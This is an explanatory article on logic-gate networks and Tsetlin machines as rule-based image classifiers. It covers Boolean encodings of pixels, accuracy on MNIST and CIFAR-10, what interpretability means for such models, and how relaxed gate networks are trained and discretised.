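# Logic-gate networks and Tsetlin machines as rule-based image classifiers

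## Rule-based image classifiers and the tests applied to them

An image classifier is a program that takes the pixel values of an image and returns one label from a fixed list, such as the digits 0 to 9. The usual design is a convolutional neural network, which computes the label by multiplying pixel values by learned numbers and adding the products. Logic-gate networks and Tsetlin machines instead use Boolean operations, which act on values that are either 0 or 1. A logic-gate network is a layered circuit in which every node applies one Boolean function to two inputs. A Tsetlin machine is a collection of AND-rules, each of which counts for or against a class when all of its conditions hold. It is named after M. L. Tsetlin, who devised the underlying learning mechanism in the Soviet Union in the early 1960s.

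Logic-gate networks and Tsetlin machines both consist of explicit rules from the pixels to the label. Whether such a model can match a convolutional network on raw pixels is a separate question from whether explicit rules still help anyone once there are tens of thousands of them.

### Boolean functions and rules over pixels

A Boolean function takes some bits and returns one bit. Its truth table fully defines it by listing the output for every combination of inputs. Two inputs, A and B, have four combinations (00, 01, 10 and 11), and a function can return 0 or 1 for each, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible functions. The table lists these 16 functions in the same order as *Deep Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (Petersen, Kuehne and colleagues, 2022).

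| No. | Gate | 00 | 01 | 10 | 11 | Output is 1 when |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | constant 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | never |
| 1 | A AND B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | both are 1 |
| 2 | A AND NOT B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | A is 1 and B is 0 |
| 3 | A | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | A is 1 |
| 4 | B AND NOT A | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | B is 1 and A is 0 |
| 5 | B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | B is 1 |
| 6 | A XOR B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | exactly one is 1 |
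| 7 | A OR B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | at least one is 1 |
| 8 | A NOR B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | both are 0 |
| 9 | A XNOR B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | A and B are equal |
| 10 | NOT B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | B is 0 |
| 11 | B implies A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | always, except A = 0, B = 1 |
| 12 | NOT A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | A is 0 |
| 13 | A implies B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | always, except A = 1, B = 0 |
| 14 | A NAND B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | at least one is 0 |
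| 15 | constant 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | always |

Six of the sixteen two-input gates are degenerate, because two ignore both inputs and four ignore one. A truth table with K inputs has 2^K rows, so there are 2^(2^K) possible functions, which is already 65,536 for K = 4. Engineers call a stored truth table with K input bits and one output bit a lookup table, or LUT. A two-input gate is a LUT with K = 2.

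If each pixel in an image is a single bit, 1 for dark and 0 for blank, gate 2 can take two neighbouring pixels in the same row as inputs, with A on the left. It outputs 1 when the left pixel is dark and the right one is blank, so it detects the right-hand edge of a stroke at that position. Gates in later layers combine many of these outputs.

An AND-rule tests more pixels at once. Each of its conditions is a literal, which is an input bit or its negation. The whole rule is called a clause, and it outputs 1 when all its literals are true. A clause for the digit 1 in a 28 by 28 pixel image might require a dark pixel at row 14, column 14, and blank pixels in the same row at columns 6 and 22. An upright 1 satisfies this clause, but a 0 with an empty middle does not. An 8 whose loops meet at the centre may well satisfy it too, so one clause is rarely enough. *The Tsetlin Machine* (Granmo, 2018)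 shows a learned clause for handwritten 1s as a small grid of symbols, with a 1 where the pixel must be dark, a 0 where it must be blank, and an asterisk where it can be either. The 1s run down the middle, with 0s on either side.

Gates and clauses differ in which functions they express compactly. XOR is a single gate but takes two clauses joined by OR: (A AND NOT B) OR (B AND NOT A). A single clause can join twenty literals with AND, which would take nineteen two-input gates.

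### Weighted sums and convolutions

An ordinary artificial neuron multiplies each input by a learned weight, adds the products, and passes the total through a simple non-linear function. A neuron that takes a whole 28 by 28 image as input has 784 weights. A dark pixel in one place can make up for a blank one elsewhere, so no single pixel determines the output, whereas a clause outputs 0 if any of its literals is false.

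Like a logic gate, a neuron that reads 784 bits and compares its total with a threshold computes a Boolean function, but its truth table would have 2⁷⁸⁴ rows. The gate differs in the number of inputs it reads and the arithmetic it uses. Petersen and colleagues point out that the work in a layer of n gates grows with n, while a fully connected layer of n neurons reading m inputs needs about n × m multiplications, usually on floating-point numbers.

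A convolutional network needs fewer weights because it applies the same small grid of them, a kernel, at every position in the image. *Intelligence, physics and information* (2020) describes a typical small network for MNIST-sized images. It has two convolutional layers with 5 by 5 kernels, producing 20 and then 50 feature maps, and each layer is followed by a max-pooling step that keeps only the largest value in every 2 by 2 block. A kernel in the first layer has 25 weights and, without padding, fits into the image at 24 × 24 = 576 positions. A kernel in the second layer has 500 weights because it reads a 5 by 5 patch of all 20 maps at once. Sharing kernels across positions lets the network detect a pattern learned in one corner in the opposite corner too. A plain gate or clause cannot do this because it is tied to particular pixels, so researchers later added convolution to both logic-gate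 networks and Tsetlin machines.

### MNIST and CIFAR-10

The standard tests are two public collections of labelled images. MNIST contains handwritten digits, 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing, each a grey image of 28 by 28 pixels. In *The MNIST Database*, LeCun, Cortes and Burges explain that each digit fits a 20 by 20 box, with its centre of mass at the centre of the frame. This helps rules that test fixed pixels, because the centre pixel falls on much the same part of the digit from one 0 to the next. They report that even a linear classifier, which computes one weighted sum for each of the ten digits, gets only 12.0% of the test images wrong.

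CIFAR-10 has 50,000 small colour photographs for training and 10,000 for testing. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* lists its ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. Each image is 32 by 32 pixels, and each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so an image contains 3,072 numbers, compared with 784 in MNIST.

The larger count probably doesn't explain why CIFAR-10 is so much harder. In *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021) trained networks to tell two breeds of dog apart in synthetic pictures. Enlarging the pictures had almost no effect on how many examples the networks needed, but changing their intrinsic dimension did. Intrinsic dimension is the number of variables needed to describe how the images in a collection vary. Pope and colleagues estimate it at 7 to 13 for MNIST and 13 to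 26 for CIFAR-10, depending on a setting of the estimator. In theory, the number of examples a learner needs can grow exponentially with intrinsic dimension. The relation was looser on real datasets, and they conclude that other features of the data also matter.

MNIST and CIFAR-10 differ in how clearly their classes separate by pixel values. Chan, Rao and colleagues (2018), in *t-SNE-CUDA*, mapped the raw pixels of both datasets onto a plane with t-SNE, which tries to keep similar images close together. MNIST formed clear clusters, but in CIFAR-10, images with similar pixel values often belonged to different classes. For example, a ship on blue water can resemble an airplane in a blue sky, pixel for pixel, more than it resembles a ship at a grey dock. A rule based on particular pixels is therefore likely to respond to the background.

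With 48,000 gates in each case, Petersen and colleagues reached 97.69% on MNIST but only 51.27% on CIFAR-10, where guessing would give 10%. Networks of weighted sums also score lower on CIFAR-10, and a simple one in *Deep Learning in Classical and Quantum Physics* (2025) stayed below 50%. A good score on MNIST is therefore weak evidence that a method can classify photographs well.

### Speed in one line of research, interpretability in the other

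Researchers developed logic-gate networks mainly to classify images quickly and with little computation. Petersen and colleagues present theirs as a contribution to efficient inference, and their abstract reports a rate of more than a million MNIST images per second on a single processor core. Digital chips consist of logic gates, so a trained network translates almost directly into hardware. That is still the main attraction in later work such as *Silicon Aware Neural Networks* (2026) and *LILogic Net* (2025), which learns the wiring as well as the gates to produce compact circuits.

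Tsetlin machines were presented as interpretable from the start. Granmo describes their formulas as easy to interpret and argues that this lets people scrutinize them in safety-critical fields such as medicine. *The Convolutional Tsetlin Machine* (Granmo, Glimsdal and colleagues, 2019) then offered the convolutional version as an "interpretable alternative to CNNs". Low hardware cost was a selling point here too, but a secondary one.

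The early support for the claim consists of examples. Besides the grid for the digit 1, Granmo shows four clauses from an experiment with twelve input bits. Ten of the bits were random, the correct output was the XOR of the other two, and Granmo inverted 40% of the outputs as noise. The four clauses contain only the two relevant bits and together cover the four rows of the XOR truth table, two counting for the output and two against. These clauses are easy to read, but they have only two literals each, while a clause over an MNIST image can draw on 1,568, one for each pixel and one for its negation. The example doesn't show whether clauses stay readable at that size.

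### Traceable, checkable, understandable

Lipton (2016) argued in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that people often mean different properties when they call a model interpretable. For rule-based classifiers, it helps to distinguish three. A model is *traceable* if every operation is stated exactly and a person can follow any single decision step by step. It is *checkable* if a solver can prove or refute a stated property of the model. It is *understandable* if a person can say what a part of it responds to and predict its behaviour on new images.

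A circuit of ten gates can have all three properties. Its input is an image of 3 by 3 pixels, with a, b, c in the top row, d, e, f in the middle and g, h, i at the bottom. Four gates compute a AND b, c AND d, f AND g, and h AND i. Three more AND gates join the four results into one bit, which is 1 when the whole border is dark. The eighth gate combines this bit with NOT e, and its output, labelled "zero", is 1 for a dark ring around a blank centre. The ninth gate computes b AND e. The tenth combines the result with h, and its output, labelled "one", is 1 when the middle column is dark.

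A person can trace a decision in ten steps with pencil and paper. The circuit's properties are also easy to check, because there are only 512 possible images. No image can switch on both outputs, since "zero" needs pixel e blank and "one" needs it dark. Changing one pixel can turn a "zero" into a "one", as happens when the hole in the ring is filled in. A person who knows that the circuit looks for a ring and for a middle column can predict, without going through the gates, that an entirely dark image comes out as "one" and that a stroke down the left side gets no label.

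Traceability is the weakest of these properties. A convolutional network technically has it too, since anyone with the weights can repeat every multiplication. The steps in a gate circuit are only simpler and free of rounding.

Gate networks do have a practical advantage in checkability. In *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification*, Kresse, Yu and colleagues (2025) checked trained networks for fairness with a SAT solver, a program that decides whether any assignment of 0s and 1s makes a Boolean formula true. They wrote two copies of a network into one formula and required that the two inputs differ only in a sensitive attribute such as ethnicity, that the network be confident about one of them, and that the two labels differ. Any solution is a concrete case of unfair treatment. If the solver proves that there is none, the network is fair in this sense for every possible input.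 The networks had three layers of 50 to 300 gates and classified tables of personal data. The solver finished within eight hours at every network size on four of the five datasets, but on the fifth, which had the most features, it mostly ran out of time above 100 gates per layer. Kresse and colleagues leave complex image tasks for later work, so their results are good evidence for circuits of up to 900 gates but only suggestive for one of 48,000.

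How well people understand a model depends on them as well as the model, so measuring understanding requires human participants. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) used a survey to measure how well people understood mathematical formulas. Participants answered multiple-choice questions about a formula's output and how it behaves as one variable changes within an interval, and were scored on the share of correct answers. A similar survey could test how well people understand a clause or a gate, using new images.

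A model can be fully traceable and still fail such a test. One of the CIFAR-10 networks that Petersen and colleagues trained has four layers of 12,000 gates each, connected at random. A person working through one gate per second would need more than thirteen hours to follow a single image through it. Lipton argues more generally that an unwieldy list of rules can be less transparent than a compact neural network.

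Length is one problem, but even a small circuit can be hard to interpret. Any one output gate in that network depends on at most fifteen gates, itself included, and sixteen input bits, so it is hardly bigger than the ring-and-column circuit. Random wiring produces three-gate combinations such as (p XOR q) implies (r NOR s), where p, q, r and s are pixels scattered across the frame. This outputs 0 when exactly one of p and q is dark and at least one of r and s is dark, and 1 otherwise. That description is complete and correct, but it doesn't correspond to any edge, stroke or shape that a person could look for in a new image. The full network adds up 1,200 such output gates for each class.

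## Turning an image into bits

Gates and clauses accept only zeros and ones, but MNIST and CIFAR-10 store pixels as brightness values from 0 to 255, so the designer must choose a conversion before training. If the conversion gives two brightnesses the same bits, no later gate or clause can distinguish them. The conversion also determines what a rule can describe, because a literal means whatever its input bit means, such as "this pixel is dark" or "there is an edge here".

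### One threshold for handwritten digits

The simplest conversion compares every pixel with one threshold. Wang, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Compact Boolean Networks*, scale MNIST pixels to between 0 and 1 and round them to 0 or 1. Values of 128 and above on the original scale become 1 and lower values become 0, so each image becomes 784 bits. Petersen, Kuehne and colleagues (2024), in *Convolutional Differentiable Logic Gate Networks*, also use one bit per pixel for all their MNIST models.

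Thresholding discards seven of the eight bits that each pixel takes up in the file. On MNIST, the loss is mostly the grey fringe along the pen strokes, and it seems to matter very little. A network that Wang and colleagues trained on thresholded images classified 99.38% of the test digits correctly, so thresholding can account for at most 0.62 percentage points of error. The loss matters more for photographs, because much of their content lies in the middle tones.

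### The thermometer code

A thermometer code compares each value with several thresholds and records one bit per comparison. As the value rises, the row of bits fills with ones from one end, like the column in a thermometer. In their 2022 work on CIFAR-10, Petersen and colleagues used three thresholds for the smaller networks, at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 of full brightness. For the larger networks, they used 31 thresholds spaced 1/32 apart.

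A red value of 150 is 0.588 of full brightness. With thresholds at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, its code is 110, because it exceeds the first two but not the third. With 31 thresholds, it exceeds the eighteenth (0.563) but not the nineteenth (0.594), so its code is eighteen ones followed by thirteen zeros. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 such values, so it becomes 9,216 bits with three thresholds and 95,232 bits with 31.

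| Thresholds per value | Code for 150 | Values with the same code | Bits per CIFAR-10 image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 128 to 255 | 3,072 |
| 3 | 110 | 128 to 191 | 9,216 |
| 7 | 1111000 | 128 to 159 | 21,504 |
| 31 | 18 ones, 13 zeros | 144 to 151 | 95,232 |

Thermometer coding uses many bits to store little information. Fojcik, Mikalauskas and colleagues (2026) point out in *ResoLUT* that K thermometer bits distinguish only K + 1 levels and so hold log₂(K + 1) bits of information. For K = 31 that is 5 bits, which an ordinary binary number could store in five digits.

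Binary digits are hard for a simple rule to use, though. Going from level 15 to level 16 changes all five digits, from 01111 to 10000, and the last digit only indicates whether the level is odd or even. A thermometer bit indicates whether the pixel value is above a fixed threshold, and neighbouring levels differ in a single bit. A rule can also combine two thermometer bits from the same pixel value to select a range. For example, "above 0.25 AND NOT above 0.75" selects the middle tones.

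Random wiring can give a gate two bits of the same value, which limits what the gate can compute. A value above a high threshold is also above every lower one, so the two bits take only three of the four possible combinations, and the gate's sixteen possible functions reduce to eight distinct ones. For example, AND returns the bit for the higher threshold, and OR returns the bit for the lower one. Fojcik and colleagues, who build networks from four-input lookup tables, avoid this by making each table that reads the image directly take its bits from four different pixel positions.

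The thresholds also determine which edges a rule can detect. With three thresholds, neighbouring pixels of 130 and 190 both become the bits 110, so the edge between them is lost. Neighbouring pixels of 126 and 130 become 100 and 110, so their bits differ as they would at a real edge, although the difference is barely visible in the picture. More thresholds catch fainter edges, but they also create more places where a trivial difference flips a bit.

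### How many thresholds help

Bigger networks tend to use more thresholds. Wang and colleagues use 3, 7 or 31, depending on the size of the model. *Overcoming Kernel Redundancy for Scaling Logic Gate Networks* (2026) describes a four-stage convolutional network with 31 thresholds per colour, and Fojcik and colleagues use up to 63 in the first layer of their network.

There is little evidence that the extra bits help a gate network. In 2022 Petersen and colleagues reported 57.39% accuracy with 512,000 gates and 3 thresholds, and 60.78% with 1.28 million gates and 31 thresholds, so the effect of the thresholds can't be separated from that of the added gates. *LILogic Net* offers a better comparison because it kept the network at 8,000 gates. Going from 4 thresholds to 7 raised accuracy from 51.86% to 52.27% in a network that learned its wiring, and left a weaker variant at about 44%.

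In *Light Differentiable Logic Gate Networks*, Rüttgers, Aczel and colleagues (2025) varied the number of thresholds for an ordinary convolutional network and a convolutional gate network on CIFAR-100. The ordinary network improved with more thresholds, but the gate network didn't. They attribute this to the gate network's random, fixed wiring. Their explanation is plausible because, with 31 thresholds, a window of 3 by 3 pixels in three colours holds 837 bits, and a gate that draws two of them at random will seldom get a useful pair. But they did not repeat the experiment with learned wiring, and the gain of 0.41 points in *LILogic Net* is too small to show whether they are right.

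Coarse input lowers the accuracy of ordinary networks. On the three-threshold code, Petersen and colleagues trained a fully connected network with 12.6 million parameters and got 50.79%, slightly less than their gate network with 48,000 gates. The best fully connected networks they cite reach 65.8% to 74.3%, but those networks received all 256 brightness levels and were trained with data augmentation or a teacher network. Part of the accuracy gap between gates and weighted sums may therefore come from the difference in input. *From MNIST to ImageNet* (2025) addresses this by reporting accuracies with both binary and continuous inputs.

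Thermometer codes can damage colour. Each threshold turns one colour into a black-and-white picture, and a convolutional gate network receives these pictures as separate channels. Wang and colleagues found that many of the pictures had lost the colour information and kept only fragments of edges. Their network also scored higher when each kernel could read only one channel (69.46%) than when each could read all of them (64.90%), which is surprising because comparing colours should help. They hypothesise that thresholding breaks up information that the colours carry jointly, so mixing channels mostly adds interference. On MNIST, which has no colour, the restriction made almost no difference. This fits the hypothesis, but MNIST scores are so close to 100% that there was little room for a difference.

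Low contrast is a related weakness. In *Uncertainty Quantification in the Tsetlin Machine*, Helin, Jiao and colleagues (2025) used a thermometer code with a resolution of 8 per colour channel and reached 65% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The 40 test images that satisfied the fewest clauses tended to be blurry and low in contrast, while those from a second model with a different training setting were closer to a single colour. They suggest that the brightness values in such images fall into a few levels, so most of the bits stay constant across the picture. Stretching the contrast beforehand might help, but they leave that to later work.

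The encoder also needs hardware. With three evenly spaced thresholds it needs only two gates per value, or 6,144 for a CIFAR-10 image, because the first two binary digits of the stored value determine all three thermometer bits. The OR of the two digits gives the lowest bit, the first digit alone gives the middle one, and their AND gives the highest. Finer codes can need far more hardware. In *Implementation and Analysis of Thermometer Encoding in DWN FPGA Accelerators* (2025), the encoder increased the number of lookup tables by a factor of up to 5.3. The data there were records of 16 numbers rather than images, with 200 thermometer bits per number. A gate count that leaves out the encoder can therefore badly understate the size of a small network.

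### Image transforms for Tsetlin machines

Researchers working on Tsetlin machines have tried a wider range of conversions. In *An Optimized Toolbox for Advanced Image Processing with Tsetlin Machine Composites*, Grønningsæter, Smørvik and Granmo (2024) tested seven on CIFAR-10. They trained separate machines on each conversion, then combined the machines. The accuracies below are for single machines with 64,000 clauses, trained without mirrored copies of the images.

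| Transform | What a bit records | What it loses | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canny edge detection | whether the pixel lies on an edge | brightness, and the strength and direction of the edge | 60.6% |
| Otsu's threshold | whether the value exceeds the one threshold that best splits this image's values into two groups | all shading within each group | 65.0% |
| Histogram of oriented gradients | whether brightness changes strongly in a given direction within a small cell | brightness, and the exact position within the cell | 67.5% |
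| Adaptive mean threshold | whether the pixel is brighter than its surroundings, less a constant | absolute brightness | 68.4% |
| Adaptive Gaussian threshold | the same, with nearer pixels counting for more | absolute brightness | 70.2% |
| Adaptive colour thermometer | whether the value exceeds each of several thresholds fitted to the pixel values | differences within a level, and a fixed meaning for each bit | 73.3% |
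| Colour thermometer | whether the value exceeds each of several evenly spaced thresholds | differences within a level | 75.4% |

An adaptive threshold handles shadows well because it adjusts to the local brightness. However, it gives an evenly lit patch the same bits whether the patch is black or white, so a clause over these bits can describe texture and outlines but not a blue sky.

The plain thermometer did best, beating the adaptive version at every number of clauses tried. Grønningsæter and colleagues had expected that evenly spaced thresholds would sometimes fall on a peak in the distribution of brightness and split up similar pixels. If that happens, it evidently does less harm than letting the thresholds move. The table reflects window size as well as lost information, because the machines looked at windows of different sizes. A search had picked the size for each transform using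 only 2,000 clauses.

### The dispute over fixed feature detectors

The most accurate gate networks trained from scratch also begin with edge detection, and researchers disagree about whether these networks count as Boolean. In 2024 Petersen and colleagues trained convolutional gate networks for CIFAR-10 in five sizes: S, M, B, L and G. S and M read the three-threshold code. B, L and G take pixel values at 5-bit precision and first pass them through fixed kernels that detect edges and curvature, with thresholds that turn the results into bits. According to the paper, the team converted these detectors into gates and included them in the published gate counts. Wang and colleagues still exclude B, L and G from their comparison, arguing that these models "include floating-point feature-extraction layers" and so are not Boolean networks.

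In principle, the conversion poses no problem. A 5-bit pixel value is a whole number from 0 to 31. A detector that reads 3 by 3 such values and applies a threshold takes in 45 bits and returns one, so it is a Boolean function however it is programmed. If the kernel weights are whole numbers, ordinary adder circuits can compute it. If the weights are fractional, the number of possible inputs is still finite, so some circuit gives the same answer as the floating-point program for every input. A team could therefore run the detectors in floating point during training and still deliver a circuit made only of gates.

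The appendix doesn't give enough detail to confirm whether Petersen and colleagues did so. It lists the learned layers and the number of input bits for each model, but not the detectors' kernels or thresholds, or how many of model B's 16 million gates belong to the detectors. Wang and colleagues don't describe the floating-point layers they object to, and they report that the official code was never released. Fojcik and colleagues list B and G as logic-gate networks without comment. Petersen and colleagues' account is coherent and nobody has produced evidence against it, so it seems reasonable to treat the finished circuits as Boolean until someone can inspect them.

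The claim that these networks work on raw pixels still doesn't hold. A thermometer code is also a fixed front end, but it encodes each value separately, so the network has to learn which pixels belong together. An edge detector builds in some of that grouping. Of the five models, the largest without an edge detector is M, which reaches 71.01% accuracy. The larger B and G models, which use one, reach 80.17% and 86.29%.

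The nine-point gain from M to B may not be due to the detectors alone, because B is also twice as wide, reads finer pixel values, and had a conventional neural network as its teacher during training. Petersen and colleagues tested several design choices by removing them one at a time, but they didn't test the detectors this way. The best CIFAR-10 network by Wang and colleagues reads 31 thresholds per colour without any detectors and reaches 72.56%. This suggests that finer input alone doesn't explain the gain, but only weakly, because that network is far smaller than B. The figure of 86.29% is good evidence that gates can classify photographs when given edge features, but much weaker evidence that they can learn such features themselves.

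The front end also matters when checking a model. If a solver receives only the learned gates and treats the edge bits as free inputs, it may report a failure for a pattern of edges that no image can produce. A proof about images therefore needs a formula that includes the edge detectors, which means their exact definitions must be known. For thermometer bits, the formula needs a smaller addition to rule out impossible codes such as 010, which would describe a pixel brighter than half but not brighter than a quarter.

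## Training a network of logic gates

Once an image is a row of bits, building a logic-gate network means choosing the gates. A small network of 48,000 gates allows 16^48,000 circuits, a number with almost 58,000 digits, so nobody can try them all. Ordinary neural networks avoid such a search by using gradient descent, which computes how a slight change in each weight would change the error, then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers it. This doesn't work on gates directly because a gate can't change slightly from AND toward OR. In 2022, Petersen and colleagues instead trained a relaxation, a continuous stand-in for the circuit, and converted it into gates at the end.

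### The relaxed gate

Before training, a random number generator assigns each gate two inputs from the previous layer, or from the image bits if the gate is in the first layer. These connections never change. A CIFAR-10 image encoded with three thresholds has 9,216 bits, which form about 42 million pairs, and a first layer of 12,000 gates tests only 12,000 of them. Petersen and colleagues found that other ways of picking pairs made little difference, as long as the gates didn't only combine neighbours. Random wiring saves storage because a program can regenerate all the connections from one seed. It needs to store only that seed and the four bits that identify each gate's function.

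During training, each bit becomes the probability that it is 1, and each gate becomes a formula for the probability that its output is 1, assuming its inputs are independent. For example, AND becomes the product AB, because two independent events with probabilities A and B both happen with probability AB. The table gives the formulas for gates 0 to 7. Gate 15 − i is the negation of gate i, so its formula is 1 minus the formula for gate i.

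| No. | Gate | Relaxed formula | Value at A = 0.9, B = 0.2 | Value of the negation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | constant 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | A AND B | AB | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| 2 | A AND NOT B | A − AB | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| 3 | A | A | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 4 | B AND NOT A | B − AB | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| 5 | B | B | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 6 | A XOR B | A + B − 2AB | 0.74 | 0.26 |
| 7 | A OR B | A + B − AB | 0.92 | 0.08 |

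When A and B are 0 or 1, the formulas reproduce the truth tables. For example, XOR of 1 and 1 gives 1 + 1 − 2 = 0.

The choice of gate also has to become continuous. Each node therefore has sixteen trainable weights, w₀ to w₁₅, with random starting values from a standard normal distribution. A softmax function turns them into probabilities, which are positive and add up to 1:

pᵢ = exp(wᵢ) / (exp(w₀) + exp(w₁) + … + exp(w₁₅))

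The node's output is the average of all sixteen formulas, weighted by these probabilities:

output = p₀f₀(A, B) + p₁f₁(A, B) + … + p₁₅f₁₅(A, B)

Suppose a node has inputs of 0.9 and 0.2, and training has given it probabilities of 0.7 for AND, 0.2 for OR, 0.1 for XOR and nearly zero for the other gates. Its output is 0.7 × 0.18 + 0.2 × 0.92 + 0.1 × 0.74 = 0.384.

The output now changes smoothly with the weights. A small increase in wᵢ changes the output at the rate pᵢ × (fᵢ − output), which is −0.143 for AND, 0.107 for OR and 0.036 for XOR. If a higher output would reduce the network's error, the next training step raises the weights of OR and XOR and lowers that of AND. Over many steps, most nodes settle on one gate.

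### From output gates to a label

The last layer has many gates for each class. In the smaller MNIST network it has 8,000, or 800 for each digit. The group sum adds up the outputs in each class's group and divides by a constant τ, called the temperature:

score of class c = (sum of the outputs in group c) / τ

Another softmax turns the ten scores into class probabilities. Training minimises the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. This loss is close to 0 when that probability is close to 1, and it grows as the probability falls. Petersen and colleagues trained in batches of 100 images for up to 200 passes through the data. They used Adam, a variant of gradient descent that rescales each step by the size of recent gradients, with a learning rate of 0.01. Plain gradient descent could become ineffective in deeper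 networks.

After training, each node keeps only its most likely gate. The node in the example becomes an AND gate, so it outputs 0 for inputs of 1 and 0. During training, the relaxed node gave 0.384 for inputs of 0.9 and 0.2. The circuit counts the ones in each group and picks the class with the highest count. The temperature no longer matters, because dividing every count by the same number doesn't change which is largest.

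The accuracies below are for the finished circuits, with the standard deviation over repeated runs. Petersen and colleagues did not use data augmentation (adding altered copies of the training images).

| Dataset | Layers × gates per layer | Total gates | τ | Test accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 6 × 8,000 | 48,000 | 10 | 97.69% ± 0.11 | 1.8 h |
| MNIST | 6 × 64,000 | 384,000 | 33 | 98.47% ± 0.05 | 5.3 h |
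| CIFAR-10 | 4 × 12,000 | 48,000 | 33 | 51.27% ± 0.26 | 1.3 h |
| CIFAR-10 | 4 × 128,000 | 512,000 | 100 | 57.39% ± 0.13 | 7.4 h |
| CIFAR-10 | 5 × 256,000 | 1,280,000 | 100 | 60.78% ± 0.12 | 24.2 h |
| CIFAR-10 | 5 × 512,000 | 2,560,000 | 100 | 61.41% ± 0.02 | 45.6 h |
| CIFAR-10 | 5 × 1,024,000 | 5,120,000 | 100 | 62.14% ± 0.02 | 90.3 h |

Adding gates eventually yields little improvement on CIFAR-10, where quadrupling them from 1.28 million to 5.12 million raised accuracy by only 1.36 points. Training settings matter about as much. Wang and colleagues retrained fixed-wiring networks with 48,000, 512,000 and 1.28 million gates in their own set-up and got 52.84%, 59.90% and 62.57%, which is 1.6 to 2.5 points more than the 2022 figures. A later method that beats the 2022 figures by two points may therefore owe its lead to better training settings.

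### Choosing the temperature

The temperature τ determines how confident the network is for a given lead in the group sum. If the correct class leads another by 20 votes, τ = 1 gives odds of e²⁰, or about 485 million to one, which leaves training almost nothing to correct. With τ = 20, the odds are only 2.7 to one, so training continues to improve the outputs.

*From MNIST to ImageNet* tested different values of τ with six layers of 64,000 gates. On MNIST digits, τ = 20 worked best, while τ = 200 lowered the final accuracy and training with τ = 1 failed to converge. At τ = 1, many output gates were always on, always off or switched in step with one another, so the group contained far fewer independent votes than gates. The best value depended on the number of output gates per class. With two classes and 32,000 gates for each, τ = 100 gave the highest accuracy, 99.27%. With 67 classes and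 about 955 gates for each, τ = 10 reached 83.42%, compared with 62.12% for τ = 100 and 56.78% for τ = 1.

Larger groups thus need a higher temperature, and the settings in the table above follow this pattern. The main text of Petersen and colleagues and the conclusion of *From MNIST to ImageNet* both give the opposite rule, but the results in both papers contradict it. The error may come from the original code of Petersen and colleagues, which used 1/τ as its setting. Their rule of thumb is that the best τ changes by a factor of 2 to √10 when there are ten times as many outputs. Independent votes would give a factor of √10, since the random variation in a sum of n such votes grows with √n.

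### The discretisation gap

Petersen and colleagues lost less than 0.1% accuracy on MNIST when they converted the relaxed network into a circuit. The loss is larger in deep networks on CIFAR-10. *Mind the Gap* (Yousefi, Plesner and colleagues, 2025) reports a loss of up to 3%, which grew with depth, in networks that had twelve layers of 256,000 gates by default.

*Task-Aware Discretization of Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (Gerlach, 2026) summarises a distinction by Kim that divides the gap into two parts. The selection gap comes from replacing the mixture with a single gate, which takes the example node from 0.384 to 0.18. The computation gap comes from replacing fractions with bits, which takes it from 0.18 to 0. Fractions can mislead because a gate's two inputs may depend on the same earlier node and so not be independent. Training can then come to rely on values that no circuit can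 produce. For example, if one input is A and the other is NOT A, their AND is always 0 in a circuit, but the relaxed formula gives A(1 − A), which is 0.25 when A is 0.5.

Yousefi and colleagues also found that many nodes never settle on one gate. In their ordinary network, 49.81% of the nodes, mostly in the early layers, still spread their probability about as widely as untrained ones. To fix this, they make each node use a single gate at every training step, chosen partly at random. For each gate, the program draws a random number u between 0 and 1, computes the Gumbel noise g = −log(−log u), and adds it to the logarithm of the gate's probability. The node then uses the gate with the highest total. This selects each gate with exactly its assigned probability, so the example node would act as AND in 70% of the steps, as OR in 20% and as XOR in 10%. Because each node applies a single gate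 to actual bits, the network trains under the conditions in which it will later run.

Picking a single gate brings back the original problem that the choice has no gradient. Yousefi and colleagues therefore use a straight-through estimator: the network computes its output with the chosen gate, but the program computes the gradients as if the node had output the noisy weighted average. They also give a mathematical reason why the noise should help. On average it adds a term to the loss that is approximately

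(π² / 12τ²) × the trace of the Hessian

where τ is now a temperature for the gate probabilities, separate from the one in the group sum, and the trace of the Hessian measures how sharply the loss curves around the current weights. The extra term steers training towards flat regions, where changing the weights does little harm. Rounding to the nearest gate is such a change. In a test that separated the two ingredients, noise alone already helped, and adding the straight-through estimator reduced the gap further but slowed training somewhat.

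Together they cut the gap by 98%, left no undecided nodes, and let the network reach the ordinary network's best accuracy 4.5 times faster. These comparisons slightly favour the new method because training stopped after 48 hours, when the ordinary network was still improving. Even with the smaller gap, the best of the noisy twelve-layer networks reached only 57.8% accuracy with about 3.1 million gates, while the five-layer network from 2022 reached 60.78% with 1.28 million.

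Gerlach proves a more general limit. A relaxed network can be optimal, with nearly all of each node's weight on one gate, and still turn into a circuit that is worse than the best circuit by a fixed amount. The small remaining weights can add up across nodes. Suppose that a class has 100 output nodes, each with 99% of its weight on the constant 0 and 1% on a gate that outputs 1 for the current image. The relaxed group sum is 1, but the circuit's count is 0, so the class loses its entire score.

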